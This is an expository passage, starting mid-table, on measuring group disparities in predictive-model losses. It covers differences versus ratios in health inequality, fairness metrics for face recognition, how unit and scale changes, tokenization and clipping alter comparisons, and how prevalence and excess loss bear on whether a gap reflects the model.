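| American Indian or Alaska Native | 6.5 | 3.4 | 98.5% | 69.4% |
| Hispanic | 0.9 | 0.7 | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.3 | 8.7 | 156.1% | 177.6% |
| Non-Hispanic White | 0.6 | 0.8 | 9.1% | 16.3% |

The two measures show opposite directions of change for two of the four groups, but in any single year they rank the groups in the same order, because every comparison has the same denominator. Keppel and colleagues recommend using both measures, especially for comparisons over time or between places. They also recommend counting adverse events, such as deaths, when comparing relative disparities across indicators, because a ratio of death rates and a ratio of survival rates can give very different impressions of the same disparity.

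Two people who both use the ratio can still disagree about how much it changed. Harper and colleagues put the increase for prostate cancer at about 16%, because they measured the change in how far the ratio was above 1, its value under equality. Healthy People 2030 divides the new ratio by the old one, which would give 9%. When the programme has no standard errors to test significance, it treats a change of less than 10% as "little or no detectable change". Under that rule, a ratio that fell from 1.09 to 1, a fall of 8.3%, would count as little or no change even though the disparity had disappeared. The difference between the groups doesn't have this problem, because it always falls by 100% when a disparity disappears.

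When standard errors are available, significance testing can also lead to different conclusions about the difference and the ratio. Huang and colleagues compare suicide rates among White and Asian people in the United States. Between 2018 and 2022, the difference fell from 11.4 to 10.7 per 100,000 and the ratio from 2.70 to 2.57. The programme classifies the difference as narrowing but the ratio as showing little or no detectable change, because the fall in the ratio was not statistically significant.

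### Why the choice is partly a value judgement

Harper and colleagues reject the conventional view that measuring an inequality is neutral and that moral judgement begins only when people ask whether it is unfair. Both descriptions of the prostate cancer trend are arithmetically correct, so an analyst who calls it progress or deterioration has already decided what matters about inequality. They argue that using the ratio alone amounts to the strict egalitarian position that only equality matters, because the ratio doesn't show how many men die.

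They illustrate this with an imaginary treatment that lowers the 2005 death rates to 2.2 per 100,000 for Black men and 1.0 for White men. The difference falls from 31.3 to 1.2, and hardly anyone dies of the disease. The ratio is 2.2, still slightly above its 1990 value, so an analyst who looked only at the ratio would have to call the result worse than 1990. (Harper and colleagues write that the ratio rises after the treatment, but that is true only in comparison with 1990. It falls from its 2005 value of 2.38.)

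The ratio between two groups can improve while the outcome gets worse for both. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, obesity rose from 13.8% to 24.1% among US men with little education, and from 8.6% to 17.1% among men with more education. The difference grew from 5.2 to 7.0 percentage points, but the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41.

These examples are a good argument against using the ratio alone, but they don't justify using the difference alone. The difference doesn't show the overall level either, since it is zero whenever two death rates are equal, whether both are 1 or both are 78. Someone who cares about both equality and the number of deaths needs the two rates, or both measures, from which a reader can work out the rates if they differ.

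Harper and colleagues find that measures of inequality across several groups involve similar judgements, including whether to weight groups by size. In one example, four groups have smoking rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 10%, and the third group's rate then rises to 40%. If an analyst averages the groups' distances from the best group's rate and divides the result by that rate, inequality rises by 11.1%. If the analyst uses the mean rate in both steps instead, inequality falls by 7.1%, although nobody's health has improved. The average distance from the mean is 12.5 percentage points both before and after, so the fall comes entirely from dividing by a higher mean. Harper and colleagues conclude that measuring from the average implies a willingness to accept worse health for some in exchange for lower inequality.

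In another example, about priority for the worst-off, they lower either the highest or the second-highest of the same four rates by ten percentage points. The index based on distance from the best group falls by the same amount in both cases. The mean log deviation, which averages differences between logarithms, falls by 15.6% if the worst-off group improves but by only 5.2% if the next group does. An analyst who gives priority to the worst-off therefore has a reason to prefer the mean log deviation.

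Mackenbach and colleagues have argued on practical grounds that a smaller absolute difference should count as success, because relative differences are harder to reduce while health is improving. *How do trends in mortality inequalities by deprivation and education in Scotland and England & Wales compare?* objects that relative inequalities in mortality fell in both Great Britain and the United States. These cases show that the ratio can be reduced, though not that it is as easy to reduce as the difference. WHO ties the choice to the aim of a policy. In Rwanda, births among girls and women aged 15 to 19 fell from 43.7 per 1,000 in 2015 to 35.2 in 2019. The difference between the poorest and richest fifths shrank, but the ratio grew. WHO considers this a desirable result if the aim was to lower the birth rate generally, but a sign that more work is needed if the aim was faster progress among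 the poorest.

Harper and colleagues don't prefer any one measure. They ask researchers to explain the judgements behind their choice and not to rely on a single measure only because it is customary. At the time, most researchers did rely on one. King, Harper and Young (2012), in *Use of relative and absolute effect measures in reporting health inequalities*, reviewed 344 articles that ten leading journals published in 2009 and found that 75% gave only relative measures, 18% only absolute ones, and 7% both. Nearly half of the articles with only relative measures also omitted the underlying risks, so readers of about a third of all the articles couldn't calculate an absolute difference. Relying on relative measures alone was even more common in abstracts. Of the 138 that included any measure, 122 had only a relative one and three had both.

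Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie warn in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements* that researchers can easily present whichever measure best supports their chosen conclusion. Publishing both measures makes that harder.

### Two error rates in face recognition

A face recognition system turns each photograph into a numerical template, compares two templates to produce a similarity score, and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. It can make two kinds of mistake:

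- The **false match rate** is the share of comparisons between different people that the system declares to be matches.
- The **false non-match rate** is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that it fails to match.

The false match rate and the false non-match rate are each a mean zero-one error over one type of comparison, so an evaluator can treat either as a group loss. In a police search, a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, while a false non-match can leave a suspect unidentified. Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches, and testers almost always choose a threshold at which false matches are much rarer.

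Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested two ways of combining these disparities into one number. Researchers at Idiap, a Swiss laboratory, had proposed the **Fairness Discrepancy Rate**, which uses differences. Scientists at NIST, the US standards institute, had proposed the **Inequity Rate**, which uses ratios. Let $D_M$ be the largest difference between any two groups' false match rates and $R_M$ the highest of those rates divided by the lowest. Let $D_N$ and $R_N$ be the same quantities for false non-match rates, and let $\alpha$ be a weight between 0 and 1 for the importance of false matches. Then

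$$\text{FDR} = 1 - \big[\alpha D_M + (1-\alpha) D_N\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{IR} = R_M^{\,\alpha}\, R_N^{\,1-\alpha}$$

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate and the Inequity Rate both equal 1 when error rates are equal across groups. Greater disparity lowers the Fairness Discrepancy Rate towards 0 and raises the Inequity Rate. The logarithm of the Inequity Rate is a weighted average of the two log ratios.

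The team took its data from NIST's 2019 tests of 126 commercial and open-source algorithms on police booking photographs. NIST had published both error rates for eight groups defined by race and gender, and the team copied the figures by hand into a machine-readable file.

With equal weights, over 95% of the Fairness Discrepancy Rates fell between 0.9 and 1. In one example from the data, false non-match rates ranged from 1.29% to 6.54% and false match rates from 0.001% to about 0.05%, differences of 0.0525 and 0.0005. With $\alpha$, the weight on false matches, at 0.5, the measure is about 0.97, and false matches account for less than 1% of the shortfall from 1. The two differences would count equally only if $\alpha$ were about 0.99. Across the data set, too, false matches made up half of the typical algorithm's shortfall only at weights of 0.99 and above. Someone who set $\alpha$ to 0.9,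 intending to put false matches first, would still get a number that depended mostly on false non-matches.

The Inequity Rate for the same example is about 16, because the highest false match rate is 50 times the lowest and the highest false non-match rate is five times the lowest. Across the 126 algorithms, it ranged from 2.4 to 26.4 with equal weights, and both kinds of error affected it noticeably. But it has no upper limit, so a value of 16 is hard to interpret without comparing it to other algorithms' values. It also can't be calculated if any group has no false matches or no false non-matches. Howard and colleagues expect this to happen more often as testers divide people into smaller groups.

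The Fairness Discrepancy Rate gives false matches very little weight at $\alpha = 0.5$, which isn't obviously wrong. That setting treats one extra error per thousand comparisons as equally bad for both types of error, and there are far fewer extra false matches per comparison. But a single search can involve a huge number of comparisons between different people. If police compare a photograph with those of a million other people, a false match rate of 0.001% produces about 10 false matches and a rate of 0.05% about 500. A weight of 0.99 or more may therefore be reasonable for such searches. An evaluator who uses differences has to choose the weight to suit the application.

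### The Gini-based alternative

Howard and colleagues proposed a third measure based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For $n$ groups with error rates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and mean $\bar{x}$, their version is

$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The second factor is half the average difference between groups, divided by the mean. The first factor corrects for the small number of groups, so that $G$ runs from 0, when all groups have the same error rate, to 1, when one group has all the errors. The **Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability**, or GARBE, is $\alpha$ times the coefficient for false matches plus $1-\alpha$ times the coefficient for false non-matches. With equal weights, GARBE ranged from 0.165 to 0.618 across the 126 algorithms. The median coefficients were 0.74 for false matches and 0.33 for false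 non-matches, so neither dominated GARBE.

The researchers judged the three measures by whether both kinds of error contribute in an intuitive way, whether the scale has recognisable reference points, and whether the measure still works when a group has no errors. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate failed the first test, the Inequity Rate failed the other two, and GARBE passed all three. But the researchers developed GARBE alongside these criteria, so this result is not independent evidence that it is better.

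GARBE may look like a compromise between a difference and a ratio, but it is a relative measure. For two groups, the formula simplifies to

$$G = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{x_1 + x_2} = \frac{R-1}{R+1}$$

where $R$ is the loss ratio. It always ranks pairs of losses in the same order as the ratio does. For the two invented models, it rises from 0.33 to 0.40, so anyone who preferred the second model for its smaller difference would find no support here.

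$G$ is also of limited help when error rates are zero. Like Yeh and colleagues' $e_r$, it is 1 whenever exactly one of two groups has no errors, whatever the other group's error rate. If no group has any errors, the formula divides zero by zero. This would happen with false match rates in the researchers' own example of a useless but perfectly fair system, which declares every pair of faces a non-match and so gives every group a false match rate of 0% and a false non-match rate of 100%. The researchers also warn that an evaluator can lower $G$ by merging groups, and they recommend reporting how the groups were formed.

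Because of systems like that one, Howard and colleagues advise buyers to consider GARBE together with overall accuracy. They discarded every algorithm that another beat on both accuracy and equality, leaving nine of the 126. One of the nine had an overall false non-match rate of 0.22% and a GARBE of 0.54, while another had 0.38% and 0.37. The second is more equal but fails to recognise people in 16 more of every 10,000 genuine comparisons, and the buyer has to decide whether the greater equality justifies the extra errors.

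### What standard-setters and NIST adopted

*Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (Vemury and Howard, 2022) describes a working draft of ISO/IEC 19795-10, the international standard for measuring how biometric systems perform across demographic groups. For two groups, the draft included a difference and a ratio. For more than two, it included the worst error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, and a Gini-based measure of spread. The drafters had deprecated aggregate measures and had not decided how to handle a group with no errors. They planned to publish the standard in September 2024, and the final version may differ from the draft on any of these points.

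NIST also keeps the two error rates apart. Its *FRTE Demographics* table, last updated in March 2025, has separate sections for false matches and false non-matches, and NIST notes that their relative importance depends heavily on the application. For each algorithm, NIST lists the best and worst groups' error rates, along with the worst rate divided by the best, by the arithmetic mean and by the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of $n$ rates). It also lists the Gini coefficient and a mean absolute log ratio. To calculate the log ratio measure, NIST divides each group's rate by the geometric mean, takes the base-10 logarithm, drops the sign and averages the results. NIST describes its summary measures as drafts.

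The table below shows these measures for the five ethnic groups' losses in the invented data set and for two invented sets of false match rates. The Gini coefficients use Howard and colleagues' formula. NIST describes its own Gini coefficient as the mean absolute difference divided by the mean and doesn't mention halving the result, as that formula does, so its figures may not be directly comparable.

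| Measure | Ethnic groups' losses | False match rates of 1, 1, 1 and 100 per million | False match rates of 0, 1, 1 and 100 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst ÷ best | 1.41 | 100 | Undefined |
| Worst ÷ arithmetic mean | 1.19 | 3.88 | 3.92 |
| Worst ÷ geometric mean | 1.20 | 31.6 | Undefined |
| Mean absolute log ratio | 0.036 | 0.75 | Undefined |
| Gini coefficient | 0.076 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The choice of mean hardly matters for the ethnic groups, but it matters a great deal when one group's rate is 100 times the others', because that rate pulls up the arithmetic mean. With four groups, the worst rate can never be more than four times the arithmetic mean. Its ratio to the geometric mean has no such limit, but the geometric mean is zero if any group has no errors. Only the arithmetic-mean ratio and the Gini coefficient can still be used in the last column, and both are already close to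 their maximum.

Groups with zero false matches are a realistic problem. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is three in 100,000 comparisons, then compares people within 50 groups defined by five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes. At that rate, a group would need about 33,000 comparisons to produce one false match on average. For false non-matches, which are much more common, NIST compares only regions of birth.

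NIST also uses these small groups to compare women with men. For each of the 25 combinations of region and age, it divides women's false match rate by men's, then takes the geometric mean of the 25 ratios. This is equivalent to averaging the log ratios, so opposite disparities cancel. Calculating the ratios within each combination also ensures that NIST compares women with men of the same region and age range, which comparing all women with all men would not.

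There is no column for the difference, but anyone who wants it can subtract the best rate from the worst.

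## How does the scale of the loss change the comparison?

An evaluator can report the same mistakes as an error rate or an accuracy, and the same log loss in different units. These choices can change the gap between two groups, the ratio, or both, without affecting the model or the people it serves.

### What each transformation preserves

Changing units usually multiplies every loss by a constant, which rescales the gap but doesn't change the ratio. Log loss is in **nats** with a natural logarithm and in **bits** with a base-2 logarithm, and one nat is 1.44 bits. In the invented data set, the younger and older halves have losses of 0.20 and 0.40 nats, or 0.289 and 0.577 bits. The gap goes from 0.20 nats to 0.289 bits, but the ratio is still 2. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, note that changing the base also preserves the order of the scores.

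Adding a constant to both losses changes their ratio but not the gap between them. With the losses in nats, adding 1 to both lowers the ratio to 1.17 and subtracting 0.15 instead raises it to 5, while the gap stays at 0.20. A ratio is therefore meaningful only if zero has a fixed meaning, such as "no errors". For example, calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C makes no sense, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, which sets zero at a different temperature.

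The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens distinguished ratio scales, which have a meaningful zero, from interval scales, which have fixed units but an arbitrary zero. Yeh and colleagues cite this classification and treat the difference and the ratio as two scales for measuring fairness. But the classification applies to the losses themselves, so if a loss has no meaningful zero, its ratios are meaningless.

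| Change to every loss $L$ | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by $k$ | $k$ times as large | Same |
| Add $c$ | Same | Different |
| Subtract from 1 | Same | Different |
| Take the square root | Different | Square root of the old ratio |
| Take the exponential, $e^L$ | Different | $e$ to the power of the old gap |

### Errors and accuracies

If a model's error rates for two groups are 1% and 2%, the ratio of the second to the first is 2. For the corresponding accuracies, 99% and 98%, the ratio is about 0.99. The absolute difference is 0.01 in both cases. The ratio changes because zero means "no errors" on the error scale and "no correct answers" on the accuracy scale.

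In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave language models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. The table below compares two models on 225 planning problems, which they were told to reason through step by step. The differences and ratios are calculated from the numbers of right and wrong answers implied by Yang's percentages.

| | Accuracy, standard English | Accuracy, African American English | Difference (points) | Ratio of errors | Ratio of accuracies |
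|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen model | 98.7% | 92.4% | 6.2 | 5.7 | 1.07 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8% | 4.0% | 5.8 | 1.06 | 2.4 |

The two differences are similar, but the ratio of errors makes Qwen look far more unequal, and the ratio of accuracies makes Llama look worse. Qwen rarely fails and Llama rarely succeeds, and a ratio is most sensitive when the values are close to zero, as the bounds of Yeh and colleagues imply. (Qwen made only three errors in standard English, so 5.7 is a rough figure.)

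A fairness rule based on ratios can be strict or lenient depending on whether it compares accuracies or error rates. For example, accuracies of 99% and 80% satisfy a rule that the lower must be at least 80% of the higher, even though the error rates are 1% and 20%, so one group has 20 times as many errors per person. The ratio of error rates is usually more relevant when mistakes cause the harm, but the ratio of accuracies may be more useful when successes are rare and valuable.

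### Squared errors and their roots

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, with mean squared errors of 4 for one group and 16 for another. The ratio is 4. Many evaluators report the square root instead, because it is in days rather than squared days. The roots are 2 and 4, so their ratio is 2. Both ratios are correct, but a reader has to square the ratio of roots before comparing it with a ratio of mean squared errors from another paper.

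The gap between two groups' mean squared errors doesn't determine the gap between their roots. Mean squared errors of 4 and 16 differ by 12, and their roots differ by 2. Mean squared errors of 100 and 112 also differ by 12, but their roots differ by only 0.58. The groups' roots also don't average to the overall root mean squared error. If the groups with errors of 4 and 16 are the same size, the overall mean squared error is 10 and its root is 3.16, while the average of the groups' roots is 3. To get the overall root, an evaluator has to average the squared errors first and then take the root.

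Errors in predicting an amount often grow with the amount. If a model overestimates a typical $1,000 bill in one group by $100 and a typical $10,000 bill in another by $1,000, the second group's absolute error is 10 times the first's, although both errors are 10% of the bill. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) recommends also scoring forecasts after taking the logarithm of both the prediction and the outcome. The absolute error then approximates a relative error, which is 0.095 for both groups in this example.

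When they did this with European COVID-19 forecasts, the ranking of the models changed, and failures to predict the start of an upswing counted for more. They acknowledge the opposite view, that extra weight on large numbers is desirable because it directs attention to the situations that matter most for public health, and attribute it to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021). For groups of people, the choice depends on whether an extra $1,000 of error does more harm than an extra $100 regardless of the size of the bill, or whether the harm depends on that size.

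### Log loss for continuous outcomes

For a continuous outcome such as a distance, a model gives a probability density, meaning a probability per unit of the outcome, because it can't usefully give a probability to every exact value. The loss is minus the logarithm of the density at the actual value, so it is negative when that density exceeds 1.

Suppose two groups' mean losses are −0.5 and 0.3 with distance in metres. Their ratio is −0.6, which has no sensible interpretation. The density per centimetre is a hundredth of the density per metre, so switching to centimetres raises every loss by $\ln 100$, or 4.605. The group losses become 4.105 and 4.905, and their ratio becomes a plausible-looking 1.19, but in millimetres it would be 1.12. The difference between the losses is 0.8 in all three units.

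The gap of 0.8 means that the geometric mean of the densities the model assigns to the actual outcomes is $e^{0.8} \approx 2.23$ times as high for the first group as for the second.

Even the gap between the groups' losses is sure to stay the same only under a linear change of units. Bosse and colleagues point out that the difference in log score between two forecasts of the same outcomes is unchanged by any strictly monotonic transformation, such as taking logarithms, because both scores change by the same amount. Two groups have different outcomes, however, so their losses needn't change equally. Predicting the logarithm of distance instead of distance lowers each person's loss by the logarithm of that person's distance. If those logarithms average 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, the losses of −0.5 and 0.3 become −0.5 and −0.7, and the second group now has the lower loss.

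### Perplexity

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss is usually the mean log loss per token. Many papers report **perplexity**, which is $e$ to the power of that loss in nats. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 10 equally likely tokens.

Losses of 2.0 and 2.3 nats per token give perplexities of 7.39 and 9.97. The ratio of the losses is 1.15, but the ratio of the perplexities is 1.35, which is $e^{0.3}$. A difference in loss is a ratio in perplexity:

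$$\frac{e^{L_b}}{e^{L_a}} = e^{L_b - L_a}$$

Losses of 2.0 and 2.3 give a perplexity ratio of 1.35, as do losses of 1.0 and 1.3, but the difference in perplexity is 2.58 for the first pair and 0.95 for the second. Taking the ratio of two perplexities is therefore equivalent to taking the difference between the two losses.

The same relationship holds for ordinary predictions. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* interprets the exponential of the mean log score as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the forecaster gave to what happened. In the invented data set, this mean is 0.82 for the younger half and 0.67 for the older half. The older half's loss is twice the younger half's, but the geometric means differ by a factor of only 1.22.

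### When groups' texts split into different numbers of tokens

Loss per token is comparable between groups only if a token represents a similar amount of text in each. Yang found that nine models all had higher losses on the African American versions of the problems. The gap averaged 0.56 nats per token and ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 across the models. In a separate set of tweets and their standard rewrites, the African American versions also needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word.

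In that situation, the gap per token understates the difference in total loss. Suppose a passage takes 100 tokens at 2.0 nats each in one dialect and 105 tokens at 2.5 nats each in another. The second dialect's loss is 1.25 times the first's per token, but 1.31 times in total (262.5 nats against 200). The gap per token can also exaggerate the difference in total loss, as in Yang's tests on computer-generated dialect texts, where the Singaporean versions had a much higher perplexity than standard English but usually needed fewer tokens.

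Across languages, the distortion can reverse the result. *Apples to Apples? (2026)* explains that a model trained on little text in a script splits such text into very small pieces, sometimes single bytes, and that dividing the total loss by so many pieces makes the average look low. For example, a sentence might have a total loss of 60 nats over 20 tokens in English and 90 nats over 60 tokens in another language. The second language's loss per token is half as high, although its total loss is 50% higher. In the paper's tests of the BLOOM models on Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, loss per token was lowest for Russian, even though BLOOM's training data contained very little Russian.

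Dividing by bytes or characters introduces other problems. Letters in the Latin alphabet usually take one byte, while Khmer characters typically take three, so the same total loss looks smaller per byte in Khmer. Chinese uses few characters and bytes to express a given meaning, and BLOOM's losses per byte and per character were highest for Chinese, its second-largest training language of the four. Schaeffer and Koyejo write the relationship as

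$$\text{loss per byte} = \text{tokens per byte} \times \text{loss per token}$$

Loss per byte is loss per token multiplied by tokens per byte. This formula is mainly meant for comparisons between tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), but it also affects comparisons between groups. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats per token on any text. If one group's text has 0.25 tokens per byte and another's has 0.30, the losses are 2.7 and 3.2 nats per byte, even though the model has learnt nothing about either group.

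*Apples to Apples?* recommends comparing total loss on sentences with the same meaning. In tests of 50 small models covering ten languages, the rankings by loss per token, byte or character closely followed the number of tokens, bytes or characters, but the rankings by total loss did not. Because a sentence has many valid translations, the result could depend on which one is used. With two independent German translations of the same English text, comparisons based on 100 sentences or fewer were unstable, but they became stable at around 500. The researchers acknowledge that total loss may still reflect differences between the languages themselves. The method also requires parallel texts, which evaluators rarely have for groups of people who write about different things.

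A gap can be more than an artefact of different token counts. Yang also tested the models with the problems tokenized one character at a time. The accuracy gap between the dialects widened for five models and narrowed for four, with no significant overall change. Yang didn't retrain the models, so this test doesn't rule out an effect of tokenization during training.

### Extreme losses

Log loss is skewed because most predictions have a small loss, but a confident mistake can have a very large one. If the model gives an outcome a probability of 0.001 and it happens, the loss is 6.9 nats. That one person adds 0.07 nats to the mean loss of a group of 100, but less than 0.001 nats to the mean loss of a group of 8,000.

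In the invented data set, group E has 100 people and a loss of 0.410. If one of those people has a loss of 6.9, the other 99 average 0.344, which is similar to the losses of groups B, C and D. More than half of the gap between groups E and A would then come from that one person's prediction. If the model had given that person's actual outcome a probability of zero, group E's loss and the overall loss would both be infinite.

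The usual remedy is **clipping**, which replaces probabilities very close to 0 or 1 with less extreme ones. The clipping limit determines the largest possible loss. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification (2026)* uses a limit of $10^{-6}$, which caps the loss at 13.8 nats. The widely used Python function *sklearn.metrics.log_loss* sets its default limit by the precision of the number format, according to its scikit-learn documentation page. Assigning zero probability to something that happened therefore gives a loss of 36.0 nats in 64-bit numbers but 15.9 in 32-bit numbers. In a group of 100, one such mistake adds 0.36 or 0.16 nats to the mean loss.

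Clipping discards the differences between probabilities beyond the limit. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation (2025)* explains that log loss amounts to a weighted average, over every possible decision threshold, of how badly decisions based on the predictions turn out, and that clipping removes the thresholds outside the limits. With a limit of 0.01, for example, the loss doesn't measure how well the model would guide a doctor who tests everyone with a risk above 0.5%.

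Clipping can also weaken the incentive to predict honestly. In FluSight, a flu forecasting challenge run by the CDC, the organisers raised any log score below −10 to −10. Bracher and colleagues note that this makes the score no longer proper. For example, someone who thinks an event has a one-in-a-million chance can report zero without risking a larger penalty. For yes-or-no outcomes, clipping the predictions at both ends avoids this problem. *Calibrate, Don't Curate (2026)* proves that the best prediction is then the true probability, or the nearest limit if the true probability lies outside the range. Reporting the true probability therefore still gives the best expected score, but a model that predicts zero can score just as well if the true probability is below the lower limit.

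Another option is to compare median losses, which a few extreme values barely affect. But the median ignores how large the losses are in the worse-off half of the group. It also rewards overconfidence. Suppose everyone in a group has a 20% risk of some illness, and 20% of them become ill. A model that correctly predicts 0.2 for everyone has a median log loss of 0.22. A model that predicts zero for everyone has a median log loss of 0, although its mean is infinite. Bracher and colleagues point out that the sum or average of proper scores is also proper, but this example shows that the median isn't.

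A **bounded loss** such as squared error removes the need for clipping or medians. The mistake with a log loss of 6.9 nats has a squared error of 0.998, which adds only 0.01 to the mean of a group of 100. Squared error is still strictly proper, but it is much less sensitive to errors in small probabilities. Suppose a group's true risk is 1% and the model predicts 0.01% for everyone, a hundredfold underestimate. The model's expected squared error is only 1% higher than a correct model's (about 0.0100 instead of 0.0099), while its expected log loss is 65% higher (0.092 instead of 0.056). An evaluator who relied on squared error could easily miss the underestimate.

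Bracher and colleagues suggest that the choice of loss should depend on how harmful different errors are, and that log loss may suit cases where a single badly wrong forecast does great harm. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* reports both log loss and squared error, so readers can see whether a result depends on a few extreme predictions. For comparisons between groups, reporting both is better than using the median, because a forecaster minimizes its expected loss under either one by giving honest probabilities.

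### Which comparisons are meaningful

| Loss or score | Meaning of zero | Is the difference between groups meaningful? | Is the ratio meaningful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | No errors | Yes, as extra errors per person | Yes, but unstable near zero |
| Accuracy | No correct answers | Yes, the same size as for error rates | Yes, but for successes and not errors |
| Mean squared error | Every prediction exactly right | Yes, in squared units | Yes |
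| Root mean squared error | Every prediction exactly right | Yes, in the outcome's units | Yes, the square root of the ratio above |
| Mean absolute error | Every prediction exactly right | Yes, in the outcome's units | Yes |
| Log loss, separate outcomes such as yes or no | Probability 1 for everything that happened | Yes, as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities | Yes, but sensitive to extreme predictions and clipping |
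| Log loss, continuous outcomes | Nothing fixed, since it depends on the units | Yes, if both groups' outcomes are on the same scale | No |
| Language-model loss per token | Probability 1 for every token | Only if the groups' texts split into tokens similarly | Only under the same condition |
| Perplexity | Impossible, since the minimum is 1 | Hard to interpret, since it depends on the level | Yes, under the same condition as loss per token |
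| Total loss on texts with the same meaning | Probability 1 for every token | Yes, but it grows with the amount of text | Yes |

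## Does a gap show that the model serves one group worse?

A loss gap shows that a model's predictions were less accurate for one group, but the model may not be the cause. If one group's outcomes are harder to predict from the available information, even the best possible model will have a gap.

### The effect of prevalence

The **prevalence** of an outcome is the share of a group that has it. Suppose the outcome occurs in 5% of one group and 30% of another, and a model predicts exactly those probabilities: 0.05 for everyone in one group and 0.30 for everyone in the other. With prevalence $p$, the mean log loss is

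$$-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

A model that knows only how common the outcome is in each group, and predicts that rate for everyone in the group, has an expected log loss of 0.199 at a prevalence of 5% and 0.611 at 30%, a ratio of 3.1. The loss differs because a person's outcome is more uncertain at 30% than at 5%. It is highest at 50%, where it is 0.693, and falls back to 0.199 at 95%.

Other losses show a similar gap. Squared error is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.048 for one group and 0.210 for the other. If decisions use a probability cut-off of 0.5, the model predicts "no" for everyone, and the error rates are 5% and 30%.

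Many published comparisons are hard to interpret because a gap in accuracy can come from a difference in prevalence. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), the accuracy of a model that looks for enlarged hearts on chest X-rays ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded information such as demographics. A model that never reported an enlarged heart would produce the same range if prevalence in those groups ranged from 6% to 20%.

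### Excess loss and skill scores

**Excess loss** is a group's loss minus the lowest loss achievable for that group with the same inputs. A better model could remove it without new information about people.

The lowest achievable loss is usually unknown, so evaluators can instead compare the model with a simple baseline. A **skill score** does this by dividing the group's loss by the loss from predicting the group's prevalence for everyone:

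$$\text{skill}_g = 1 - \frac{L_g}{L_g^{\text{prevalence}}}$$

Perfect predictions have a skill of 1, and predictions only as good as always predicting the prevalence have a skill of 0. Suppose a model's losses for the two groups above are 0.18 and 0.55.

| Prevalence | Loss from predicting only the prevalence | Model's loss | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.199 | 0.18 | 0.093 |
| 30% | 0.611 | 0.55 | 0.100 |

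The loss ratio is 3.1, but the model improves on the baseline by about the same proportion in both groups. The invented data set could be similar. If the outcome occurred in 7% of the younger half and 20% of the older half, their losses of 0.20 and 0.40 would give skills of 0.21 and 0.20.

Two groups can have equal skill scores but different excess losses, because the inputs may contain more information about one group. If the lowest achievable losses in the table's two groups were 0.17 and 0.45, the excess losses would be 0.01 and 0.10. A better model could then reduce loss far more in the group with the higher prevalence, even though that group already has a slightly higher skill score.

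### Why the lowest achievable loss is rarely known

To calculate the lowest achievable loss, an evaluator would need the true probability of the outcome for every combination of inputs. With many inputs, most combinations occur once or never, so nobody can observe how often the outcome follows them. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that the best possible classifier is typically unavailable, so researchers often can't estimate unavoidable error directly.

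Chen and colleagues tried three methods of estimating the lowest achievable error rate on US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For men, a nearest-neighbour method, which looks at people with similar inputs, gave a range of 10% to 19%, while a method based on the statistical distance between high and low earners gave 0.1% to 4%. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong. All three methods gave a higher upper limit for men than for women, which is some evidence that men's incomes were harder to predict, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

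Comparing the model with another one can partly answer this question. If the other model uses the same inputs and has a loss of 0.15 for a group where the original has 0.18, the original's excess loss for that group is at least 0.03, apart from sampling error. Failing to find a better model is much weaker evidence that the original has no excess loss, because there may be a better one that nobody has tried.

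### Why the best possible model can have a gap

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which gaps to expect from a model that predicts as well as its inputs allow. They used causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In some of the graphs, the inputs influence the outcome, as when smoking raises the risk of cancer. In others, the outcome influences the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms. Groups can differ in four basic ways:

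| Setting | Direction | What differs between groups | What is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs influence outcome | How common each combination of inputs is | The probability of the outcome given the inputs |
| Outcome shift | Inputs influence outcome | The probability of the outcome given the inputs | How common each combination of inputs is |
| Label shift | Outcome influences inputs | The prevalence of the outcome | The inputs typical of people with and without the outcome |
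| Presentation shift | Outcome influences inputs | The inputs typical of people with and without the outcome | The prevalence of the outcome |

For example, covariate shift occurs if one group has more smokers but smoking is equally dangerous in both. Presentation shift occurs if a disease is equally common in women and men but causes different symptoms. Two more graphs combine the differences within each direction. In every graph, the groups differ in some unobserved factor that influences the inputs or the outcome, and group membership itself is not treated as a cause.

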